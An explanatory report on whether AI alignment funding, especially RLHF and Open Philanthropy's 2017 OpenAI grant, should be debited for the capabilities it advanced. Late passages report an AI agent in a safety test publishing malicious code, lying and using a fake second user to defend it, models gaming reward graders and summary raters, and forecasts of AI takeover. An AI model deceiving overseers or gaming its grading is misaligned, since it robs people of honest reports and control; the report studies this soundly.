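# Should the record of AI alignment funding subtract the capabilities it advanced?

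## What a funding record counts and what a negative entry would mean

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Charitable foundations and wealthy donors have paid for a good part of it, usually because they fear that very powerful AI could lead to catastrophe. Some of the work they funded also advanced AI capabilities, meaning what a system can do whether or not it does what people want. These advances made models more useful and attracted more investment, which may have brought powerful AI sooner. Many of the same donors think that speeding up powerful AI is harmful, so a full account of their giving might need to include losses, though one widely shared account lists almost none.

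### Alexander's list and its critics

Scott Alexander published *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in November 2023. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how money and careers can do the most good. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor to the movement, had collapsed in a fraud, and people associated with the movement had just taken part in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Alexander defended the movement by listing what it had achieved in about ten years, starting with some 200,000 lives saved, mostly from malaria.

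The AI part of the list begins with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Alexander credited the movement with developing it and described it as "widely considered the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT". The list later includes two seats on OpenAI's board and a part in founding Anthropic, a rival AI developer that Alexander valued at $30 billion. Alexander counted all of these in the movement's favour.

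Alexander counted anything that effective altruists had funded or done themselves. RLHF qualified because OpenAI's safety team wrote the original paper and at least two of its six authors, including the lead author Paul Christiano, identified as effective altruists. The tallies of chickens moved out of cages came to 800 million, but Alexander claimed only half because other groups had worked on the same campaigns. Alexander made no similar reduction for the AI entries.

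On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Pablo (2023) had posted a link to the essay, a user called titotal objected that its accounting was unbalanced. Titotal said Alexander had weighed only FTX and the OpenAI dispute against a long list of good things, and had left out the movement's help in starting OpenAI, which many people in AI consider a serious mistake. Titotal also asked what would have happened if the movement had never acted, since many of its members would have given to charity anyway.

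Another user, elifland, argued that 200,000 lives is a small number to the many leading effective altruists who think AI is the most important problem. Saving 200,000 of the eight billion people alive is equivalent to lowering the risk of human extinction by roughly 0.0025 percentage points, even if future generations count for nothing. An AI entry that slightly raised or lowered that risk could therefore outweigh the whole malaria programme. Yet Alexander had made little attempt to compare the AI achievements with one another or with possible harms. Elifland named RLHF, the board seats and Anthropic as entries that might be net negative, but still thought the movement had more likely than not done good overall.

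Ben West replied in the same thread that this missed Alexander's purpose. In his view, the essay was for outsiders who care about lives saved today, and it is fair to argue from an opponent's premises. Elifland mostly accepted that the audience was different, but pointed out that committed longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) were sharing the essay without that caveat. West's defence seems right about the essay as persuasion, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the list to judge whether the AI money was well spent.

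Alexander's essay had said that the movement's failures might not cancel out saving a single life, let alone 200,000. On 4 December 2023, Alexander called that sentence an unfair exaggeration in an entry on a running page called *Mistakes*, reasoning that destroying $5 billion to $10 billion is very bad at any accepted exchange rate between money and lives, and that fraud also damages social trust. The correction concerns FTX and does not change the essay's treatment of RLHF, the board seats or Anthropic.

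The blogger henryaj's *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026) lists RLHF among the ways that worried effective altruists helped to build what they feared. It also lists the discovery of scaling laws, the regularities that let developers predict how much a model will improve as they make it larger. Alexander and henryaj agree closely about what RLHF did, but Alexander counts it as a benefit and henryaj as a harm.

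### Why the successes get the attention

The habit of judging a funder by its successes has a respectable origin. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is the largest funder in this report. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, one of the two people who then approved its grants, described its approach as "hits-based giving". The approach relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as a $1 million grant that has a one in ten chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and otherwise achieves nothing. A funder who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between the two, and Karnofsky was willing to back work more than 90% likely to fail if the potential benefit was large enough.

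The fair test of a funder that expects nine in ten of its grants to fail is whether the tenth does enough good to justify the money spent on all ten, not how many fail. Peter Wildeford proposed a study along these lines in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016), and described the unsuccessful 90% of grants as having zero impact.

Counting failure as zero implies that the worst a grant can do is waste its own cost. Karnofsky's text is more careful than the slogan. In a note beside his historical examples, he warns that they focus on the magnitude of philanthropy's impact "rather than on whether the impact was positive". The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, dated November 2025, has no such note. The disappointments it lists are all cases where little happened: gene-drive research that has yet to save lives from malaria, pandemic funding that legislators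 never authorised, and science projects that stalled.

Coefficient Giving tells its staff to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best, and acknowledges that nearly all ambitious projects carry some chance of a negative outcome. But the worst case it has in mind is a badly misguided project, such as a poorly executed advocacy campaign that sets back its own cause, so the harm it considers comes from a project's failure.

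The arithmetic changes when the harm comes from a grant's success rather than its failure. If success in the earlier example of a risky grant would prevent 5,000 deaths but also cause 2,000 (both figures are invented), the expected value drops from 500 lives saved to 300, which may still be a fine grant. If success would cause 6,000 deaths, the expected value is minus 100. A more talented grantee who doubled the chance of success from 10% to 20% would then double the expected loss to 200. Picking competent people is a reasonable way to guard against harm from bungling, but it makes harm that comes from success more likely.

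### Waste, displacement and harm

A list of successes leaves out several kinds of bad outcome, which critics of alignment funding often conflate. The simplest is wasted money, as when a foundation pays two researchers for two years and the world ends up no different than it would have been without the grant.

Displaced work is what the same money or people would have produced elsewhere. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls for scrutiny of the opportunity costs of particular technical approaches, which is a valid concern even when the research succeeds. If a foundation spends its budget on one agenda when a neglected one would have done twice as much good, that is a loss, but the world is still better off than if the foundation had kept the money.

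Harm means that in some respect the world is worse off than if the foundation had kept its money in the bank. Only harm in this sense receives negative credit, an entry subtracted from the entries for good done. Harm differs from displacement in its baseline. Every grant from a fixed budget displaces some other grant, so counting displacement would require a negative entry for everything except the single best use of the money. A borderline case is a grant that draws a researcher away from safety work that another funder was already supporting. The lost work counts as a harm because it would have existed if the first funder had done nothing.

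The harm in question is mostly capabilities spillover, which occurs when work funded for safety also advances AI capabilities or increases investment in them. Whether spillover is a harm depends on one's view of faster AI. Someone who welcomes it could count RLHF as a benefit twice, once for safety and once for its role in ChatGPT. The accounting problem arises for funders who say that faster AI is dangerous but list work that sped it up among their achievements.

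Successful alignment can lead to harms other than spillover. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques may raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a malicious user too. The paper recommends that technical papers include a short assessment of whether the technique would help irresponsible or malicious people. It doesn't conclude that researchers should give up on alignment.

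A negative entry likewise doesn't show that a grant was a mistake. Most funders who accept some spillover hope for differential progress, which *Safetywashing* (2024) defines as the advance of safety properties relative to overall capabilities. The paper warns that people can easily mistake capability gains for safety progress. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a developer can train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. A funder's record may therefore overstate safety progress even before anyone subtracts the capabilities it advanced.

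*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) uses a stricter notion in its proposal for a fund for safety work. The paper describes a portfolio by a number ρ between 0 and 1, the correlation of the funded work with the main component of capability across many models and benchmarks. At ρ = 0 the work is "pure differential progress". The fund would pay only for projects whose measured ρ stays below a chosen threshold. That rule is usable for spillover that appears in test scores, but it would catch much less of the spillover that does not. For example, a technique could leave a model's benchmark results about where they were, make it far more pleasant to talk to, and bring in billions of dollars for the next model.

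### Adoption as the common cause

RLHF comes close to fitting that description, and it shows why the harm a funder does might be concentrated among its successes. An alignment technique does little good unless companies use it in the systems they build. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls RLHF the foundational alignment technique of the current era and reports that all the leading labs use it. Most funders would count that as a success. But after its first stage of training, a model behaves erratically and follows instructions badly, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that applying RLHF for helpfulness to such a model also makes it more usable.

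No company adopts an alignment agenda that fails, so it makes no product safer or better. The funding record shows it as wasted money, with safety and capabilities entries both close to zero.

Selection probably sharpens the contrast. Developers choose which safety ideas to use, and they are more likely to adopt one that also improves the product than one that costs money or makes the model duller. The ideas they adopt may therefore carry more spillover than alignment research does on average. This is an inference from commercial incentives, and it has exceptions. Alexander's list also includes persuading major AI companies to let an outside group, ARC Evals, test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, and it is hard to see how that testing improved their chatbots.

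Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, gives the historical version of the argument in *What just happened?* (2026). Ngo writes that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing capabilities at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, although the field had said it would advance alignment faster than capabilities. Ngo's account also makes it harder to divide agendas into those that succeed and those that fail. Several of the researchers behind RLHF justified it as a first step towards scalable oversight, meaning methods for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, the next step never came. If so, the larger agenda stalled while a component of it went into products around the world, which is about the worst combination for a safety funder. Ngo acknowledges being an insider with regrets, but does not claim with confidence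 that the acceleration was bad for the world.

A list of successes omits what a group chose not to do. In a comment on Ngo's essay, a member of the research group ACS recalls a retreat in early 2023 where the group discussed how much language models would gain from a scratchpad to think in and from better software around them. These looked like easy ways to advance capabilities, so the group published nothing about them and went back to theory. The commenter says one gets about zero credit for "steps not taken", and ACS had trouble keeping staff and raising money. One participant's recollection can't establish what publishing would have changed. Still, a funder who looked only at adopted work would have ranked ACS below a group that published such ideas.

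Putting a figure on the harm from RLHF, or from any other entry, requires estimating how much later the same advance would have come without the funded work and what the extra time would have been worth. Christiano doubts that RLHF was very important to ChatGPT, and if he is right, both the achievement and the harm are smaller. The harm also has to be attributed to someone. Researchers developed RLHF, their employer paid them, donors supported that employer, and companies chose to build products on it. Alexander's rule credits the movement with RLHF because some of its members did the work, and the same rule would make it responsible for the harm.

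## RLHF and the commercial success of ChatGPT

Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage in building a language model, teaches the model to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which is a different skill from doing what a user asks. Nobody knows how to write a formula that gives helpful answers a high score. But people can usually tell which of two answers they like better, and RLHF turns thousands of these choices into a score that a system can train on.

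### From backflips to InstructGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the method to simulated robots and Atari video games. A contractor watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The researchers trained a separate neural network, called the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each clip a score r, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted choice:

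P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers clip A. A one-point lead for A raises the chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Chess ratings predict winners in much the same way. The researchers then trained the robot or game player to score well on the reward model, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error to earn more reward. Contractors kept comparing new clips during training, partly to stop the system from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

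The main advance was reducing the amount of human feedback needed. These systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and having a person grade all of it would be too expensive. Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Their motive was partly safety. A system that optimises a badly chosen reward can score highly without doing what anyone wanted, and they hoped to communicate people's actual goals to the system.

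Alexander credited this paper to OpenAI's safety team, but three of its six authors worked at DeepMind. The paper acknowledges a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings and rankings. Some of that research used the same basic approach on much simpler problems, and the paper's contribution was to scale that approach up.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, moved the method to text, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 model. People chose the best of four continuations of a passage. After 5,000 such choices, the retrained model could continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its output to the original model's 86% of the time. The researchers also borrowed a penalty from earlier work to keep the model from drifting too far from ordinary language. For a prompt x and a response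 y, the model trained on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π is the probability that the new model gives to the response, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a model can find strings of words that score highly and make no sense.

Summarising was harder. After training on 60,000 human judgements, the models copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the preamble. Raters preferred these summaries to reference summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, and that the models had learned to pass it.

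OpenAI's alignment team then applied RLHF to GPT-3, a model with up to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the result InstructGPT and built it in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote model answers for a set of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised training.
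2. Contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt in a larger set, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the model from the first step to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drift like the one used in 2019.

People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks that required the model to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

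The gains on safety were more mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more when asked to be toxic, and its scores on tests of social bias did not improve. During training, the researchers prioritized helpfulness to the user, even for requests that might do harm. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so InstructGPT was learning to do tasks for which people already used the company's models.

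The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. They saw this as good for safety, because companies may not adopt a technique that makes their models worse. The same finding showed companies selling language models that they could make their products much better for very little money.

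By 2026, human comparisons are one of several sources of reward. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, where software or another model grades the result. The AI safety course described in Harvard's *Fall 2026* (2026) has a session on grading and how models exploit it.

### Christiano's defence and Habryka's objection

Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical research. In early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, he published a defence of his work on RLHF.

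Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it towards the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, and perhaps to fail completely, because people can't foresee every consequence and a capable system might behave well only until it could overpower the people judging it. He had possible remedies in mind, such as debate, where AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. But nearly all of them also required a system to learn from expensive human judgement. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to considered that impractical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong with it. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that research on its failures could begin.

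He had several replies to the charge that RLHF had sped up dangerous AI. He thought it mattered little to AI companies' revenue, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. As it became more valuable, someone else would have developed it anyway. Safety researchers were also a small share of the field and weren't trying to accelerate it, so he expected their accidental contribution to be small. And he thought it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want, which he compared to lobbying against a better tax code in the hope that painful taxes would turn the public against new ones. (He also thought that holding RLHF back would create an overhang.)

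Other critics worried that RLHF hides problems, since a model trained to look good may give its developers a false sense of security. Christiano answered that companies would otherwise cover up the same problems with cruder fixes. He thought RLHF makes the worrying failures easier to study, because researchers can use it to set up experiments where a model has an incentive to mislead its overseers.

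Christiano conceded that the most compelling argument against the work's impact was that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. Much of the benefit was supposed to come from the methods RLHF would make possible, but most of these didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected debate and related ideas to give interesting results on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and he underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100. This fits Ngo's complaint that the next step never came, and it means that having RLHF a few years early was worth less than Christiano had hoped.

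Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, was baffled by the claim that RLHF mattered little commercially. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3, which developers used, and ChatGPT, which reached the general public. For two years before ChatGPT came out and became a sensation, Habryka had argued that RLHF was removing a bottleneck to commercial use. The usual answer was that commercially minded researchers would already be working on RLHF if that were true.

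Habryka also doubted that someone else would have done the work soon. Habryka wrote that GPT-3 had been available for a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, but the gap was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens the argument. In that time, the only other capabilities-focused lab to set up RLHF was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Habryka added that defenders of RLHF had called it inevitable while also claiming that their own work on it made a difference, although if it was inevitable, they would deserve neither blame nor credit for it.

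Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF, and that doing it early was meant to allow work on the harder problems to start sooner. He thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have produced RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka didn't find the example convincing, because Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have listened to a forceful argument against the work. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams that had no connection to Christiano.

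At least some outside groups were working on the same idea. Ziegler and colleagues noted that Böhm and colleagues were concurrently using human evaluations to train a summarising model by reinforcement learning. So the idea would almost certainly have survived without OpenAI's safety team. But Habryka's objection depends on whether another company would have applied it to a model as large as GPT-3 by 2022, and Böhm's work doesn't establish that one would have.

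### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in more than its use of RLHF. OpenAI had also improved the underlying model, which it called GPT-3.5, trained it for conversation, and offered it free on a simple web page. OpenAI's earlier models were mainly for software developers, who already had access to GPT-3.5 models that followed instructions. Those models had caused no comparable excitement. Christiano therefore attributed most of ChatGPT's impact to the product and its timing. The public hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and ChatGPT made it easy to find out.

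The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two models that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on high-quality examples, without reinforcement learning, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. One participant in the discussion had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002, with poor results, and found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. ChatGPT's training for dialogue might explain that difference without RLHF. Another participant, who had been using GPT-3 the month before, found ChatGPT about equally convenient and thought the big change was that it stayed coherent for longer.

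Christiano also believed that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. The InstructGPT results give this limited support. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with the model from their first step, which had only learned to imitate the contractors, and people preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. That is a clear advantage for RLHF, but a preference rate measures how often one answer beats another, not by how much, and the winning answer may be only slightly better. A company without RLHF would also have had a reason to collect more and better examples than the 13,000 prompts used in the first step.

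Other researchers had already developed a cheaper substitute for RLHF, training models on public collections of language tasks written as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two of these collections, FLAN and T0. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, people preferred InstructGPT to each of the resulting models nearly 80% of the time. So a company that wanted a model to follow instructions had alternatives to RLHF in 2022, but the public ones were noticeably worse for the work customers wanted.

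Average quality may also be the wrong measure, because a company decides whether to release a chatbot partly by how badly it could embarrass the company. One participant suggested that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones. Habryka similarly thought that controversial remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, and that supervised training would have been a much clumsier way to control them.

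In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The bot, known internally as Sydney, became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney showed how a chatbot behaved with the next best alternative to RLHF, and RLHF made the difference between a product that could make money and one that couldn't.

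The comparison has several weaknesses. Branwen's account of the training was a guess. Sydney repeated itself a lot. Text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, another model trained without RLHF, did not, so Microsoft may have done a poor job. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted text online for it to find. Habryka granted that bad data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical. He offered to bet that Sydney would keep failing much more badly than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with supervised training alone. Sydney is decent evidence that a careless substitute for RLHF was worse, but little evidence about how a careful one would have performed.

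Overall, Christiano's evidence counts against Habryka's view that RLHF was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success. The free chat interface better explains the sudden jump in users, since similar models had been on sale without one. But RLHF probably made it easier for OpenAI to release a chatbot to the general public. Christiano's phrase "nearly as well" is also hard to reconcile with a 73% preference rate.

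### From dollars to weeks

Habryka's first estimate was that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value.

Christiano thought this was far too high. Many other things had affected AI investment, including the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the release of GPT-3, and the surprising effectiveness of the transformer (the design behind modern language models). If each received credit on the same scale, the total would be many times larger than the variation there was to explain. He also thought the public would have discovered how good the models were by the time GPT-4 came out, if not before. He thought it made more sense to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had moved forward in time, and by how much.

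Habryka then explained the estimate. Total AI investment in 2023, including what large companies spent internally, might be $200 billion to $500 billion. That total might vary by about 50% depending on market conditions and how well products did, with products responsible for half of the variation. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion of variation, and $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that amount. Habryka found this share reasonable for the most successful AI product to date, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect.

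Much of the disagreement turned out to be about the size of total AI investment. Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining it so broadly, and was probably happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He guessed that this would bring AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only one year.

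A simple calculation gives figures of the same order. If progress were proportional to spending, a year with 2% to 5% more spending would produce an extra 7 to 18 days of progress. Extra money usually buys less progress than that because good researchers and ideas are also scarce, so a gain of less than a week is plausible.

Christiano also gave a broader estimate that didn't depend on the $10 billion. He thought AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

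In the same reply he withdrew part of his objection about adding up causes. When causes are independent, their variances add up, and variance is the square of the typical deviation. Suppose AI investment typically ends up $100 billion above or below expectations. A hundred independent causes could each have moved it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100², and each would explain 1% of the variance. The effects total $1 trillion if one ignores their direction, but some raise investment and others lower it. Habryka agreed that the earlier percentages had got this slightly wrong. If the $50 billion to $125 billion is treated as a typical deviation, a $10 billion effect explains only 0.6% to 4% of the variance, so Habryka had needed to claim less for ChatGPT than either of them first thought.

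The correction doesn't remove the problem for a funding record. The causes of ChatGPT's success were not independent, since it needed a strong model, good chips and a usable product together. If everyone who supplied something essential records the whole $10 billion, the entries will add up to far more than $10 billion.

Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka guessed that the money ChatGPT attracted was three to five times as harmful as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Habryka was at least as worried about this race as about the lost time, and thought Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing leaders. When UBS estimated that ChatGPT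 had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, Habryka raised the estimate of its impact by half.

GPT-4's release date gives a rough check on the upper end of the estimate, 16 weeks. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same rush of investment, ChatGPT brought the rush forward by at most about 15 weeks. It would have brought AGI forward by less, since chips and research methods were improving anyway. ChatGPT could have brought AGI forward by 16 weeks only if the rush would otherwise have started after GPT-4's release, for instance because OpenAI had offered GPT-4 only to developers and the public had again paid little attention.

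Long after the original exchange, Christiano added a footnote to his defence, partly in response to Habryka and the physicist Michael Nielsen. His wild guess was that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, including his part in early language model training as well as RLHF, had put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI but not the top ten. He thought he might have sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI a few days closer. He had said earlier that the bigger argument for harm was that people worried about safety had helped to train language models at all.

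These figures are easy to confuse because they measure different things:

| Estimate | Made by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Habryka | Extra AI investment caused by ChatGPT |
| At least half | Habryka | RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect |
| 1–2 weeks | Christiano | How much sooner AGI arrives if AI investment is 2–5% higher |
| Less than 1 week | Christiano | The same, if the increase lasts one year |
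| 1–4 weeks | Christiano | How much later AGI would arrive if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT |
| 8–16 weeks | Habryka | How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT |
| A few days | Christiano | The effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 |

None of the estimates in days or weeks is for RLHF as a whole. Applying Habryka's share of one half to Habryka's own range gives four to eight weeks. Applying it to Christiano's range gives half a week to two weeks, though Christiano would probably choose a smaller share. Christiano's few days is an estimate for a person and Habryka's 16 weeks is for a product, so the gap between them, a factor of 30 or more, doesn't measure how much they disagree.

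One participant objected at the time that Habryka's total looked inflated, and suggested about $50 billion for the major technology companies together. Better investment data now exist. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 counted $189 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2023, including acquisitions but not companies' spending on their own research and data centres. Of this, $96 billion was private investment, close to Habryka's guess of $100 billion for startups and new organisations, so the lower part of his range looks about right.

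The same report found that private investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25 billion. That is an increase of about $22 billion, which makes $10 billion from ChatGPT look believable. But total private investment in AI fell slightly that year, so some of the new money may have come from other kinds of AI. Such a shift would still support Habryka's argument, because moving money from, say, driverless cars to language models would have sped up the work he was worried about without raising the total.

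The sums have since become much larger. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned more than $300 billion in combined capital spending, much of it for AI. These totals don't show whether ChatGPT caused a significant part of that boom or only started it a few months early, which is the same question of replaceability that Christiano and Habryka disagreed about in 2023.

### Christiano in November 2026

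Christiano is now much more worried about the near future. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and in November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover, he meant that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen facing the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

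A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three unless developers slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

Part of the danger Christiano described comes from RLHF, which he helped to invent. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, regard RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". It rewards a system for scoring highly, which is not the same as wanting to help, and more capable systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a UK AI Security Institute test of Anthropic's Claude, in which an agent published malicious code while trying to complete a task. When the software's maintainer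 got in the way, the agent lied and used a fake second user to argue that the code was reasonable.

Christiano had expected something like this. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described how a model trained to earn high ratings might start to pursue the ratings themselves, and might deceive or overpower people to get them. He thought GPT-4 could show weak examples with some help from researchers, and that GPT-5 might plausibly show convincing ones. So the 2026 lectures don't amount to an admission that he had misunderstood RLHF, but they do bear on his claim that solving the basic problem early would help researchers solve the harder ones. According to Patel's summary, Christiano now thinks that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single existing approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

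Christiano's view of how much a little time matters may also have changed. In the footnote, he argued that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did no major harm, partly because so little work to reduce the risk was going on in a typical week of 2018. Now he wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which could take six to 12 months, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). A few days are still little by comparison, but losing them from the present period does more harm than losing them from 2018. Which period lost them depends on whether the early work on RLHF brought safety research forward along with everything else.

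## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

When Christiano began working on RLHF at OpenAI, the organisation was a non-profit funded by donations, and Open Philanthropy was one of its largest donors. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for giving OpenAI $30 million over three years for general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work with one other director.

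### What Open Philanthropy wanted

OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with a bigger proposal because it wanted a close relationship with a leading AI lab. It was looking for organisations that employed top researchers, advanced the state of the art, and were openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind best met these criteria.

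Open Philanthropy expected its relationship with OpenAI to make safety research more respectable and improve the careers of people who wanted to do it. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and serious study of future policy problems.

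Open Philanthropy wrote that "the case for this grant hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It added that it would expect general support for OpenAI to be beneficial even without the partnership. It did not discuss in its published reasoning whether $30 million might help OpenAI build dangerous systems sooner.

Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties on the same page. Christiano and Dario Amodei, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to decide which labs met its criteria. The advice may still have been right, and DeepMind and OpenAI were unsurprising choices, but an outsider can't tell how much of the advice came from people with no stake in the answer.

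Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a deeper one at the end of the term, when it would consider renewing the grant. It would ask whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, or whether the partnership was helping it become one. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published any such review. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum looked for one and found neither a review nor a later grant to OpenAI in Open Philanthropy's database.

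The user guessed that OpenAI had failed the test. Another user offered a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019 and could then raise money from investors. If nobody proposed a renewal, there may have been no final review to publish.

Without a review, the evidence comes from court records, forum comments and people's memories. It concerns the difference the grant could have made through its cash, the endorsement it implied, the people it drew to OpenAI, and the board seat.

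### The cash

Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, has given the fullest account from the funder's side. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he answered questions about the board seat after reviewing correspondence from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. He put the probability that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". That part is easy to accept, since OpenAI had launched in 2015.

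Moskovitz thought that without the $30 million, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company, or that its original donors might have given more. He was sceptical that the grant had sped AI up, and hoped that taking part had slowed it down.

An anonymous participant asked why OpenAI would give away a board seat if it could have raised the money on better terms, and suggested that other funders might have demanded worse terms that would have held it back. Moskovitz answered that new organisations routinely give seats to their major backers. He recalled that Altman was friendly about inviting Open Philanthropy to join in and would not have minded if it declined.

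Another participant argued that success in research depends on runway, the time a lab can keep going before its money runs out. The participant compared research at the frontier of AI to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of being a winner, which here means a model impressive enough to attract serious investment. With n million dollars, the chance of at least one winner is

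P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

A grant of $30 million gives a lab with no other money a 26% chance. The same amount adds less for a lab that already has money. It raises the chance from about 64% to 74% for a lab with $103 million, and by less than a hundredth of a percentage point for a lab with $970 million.

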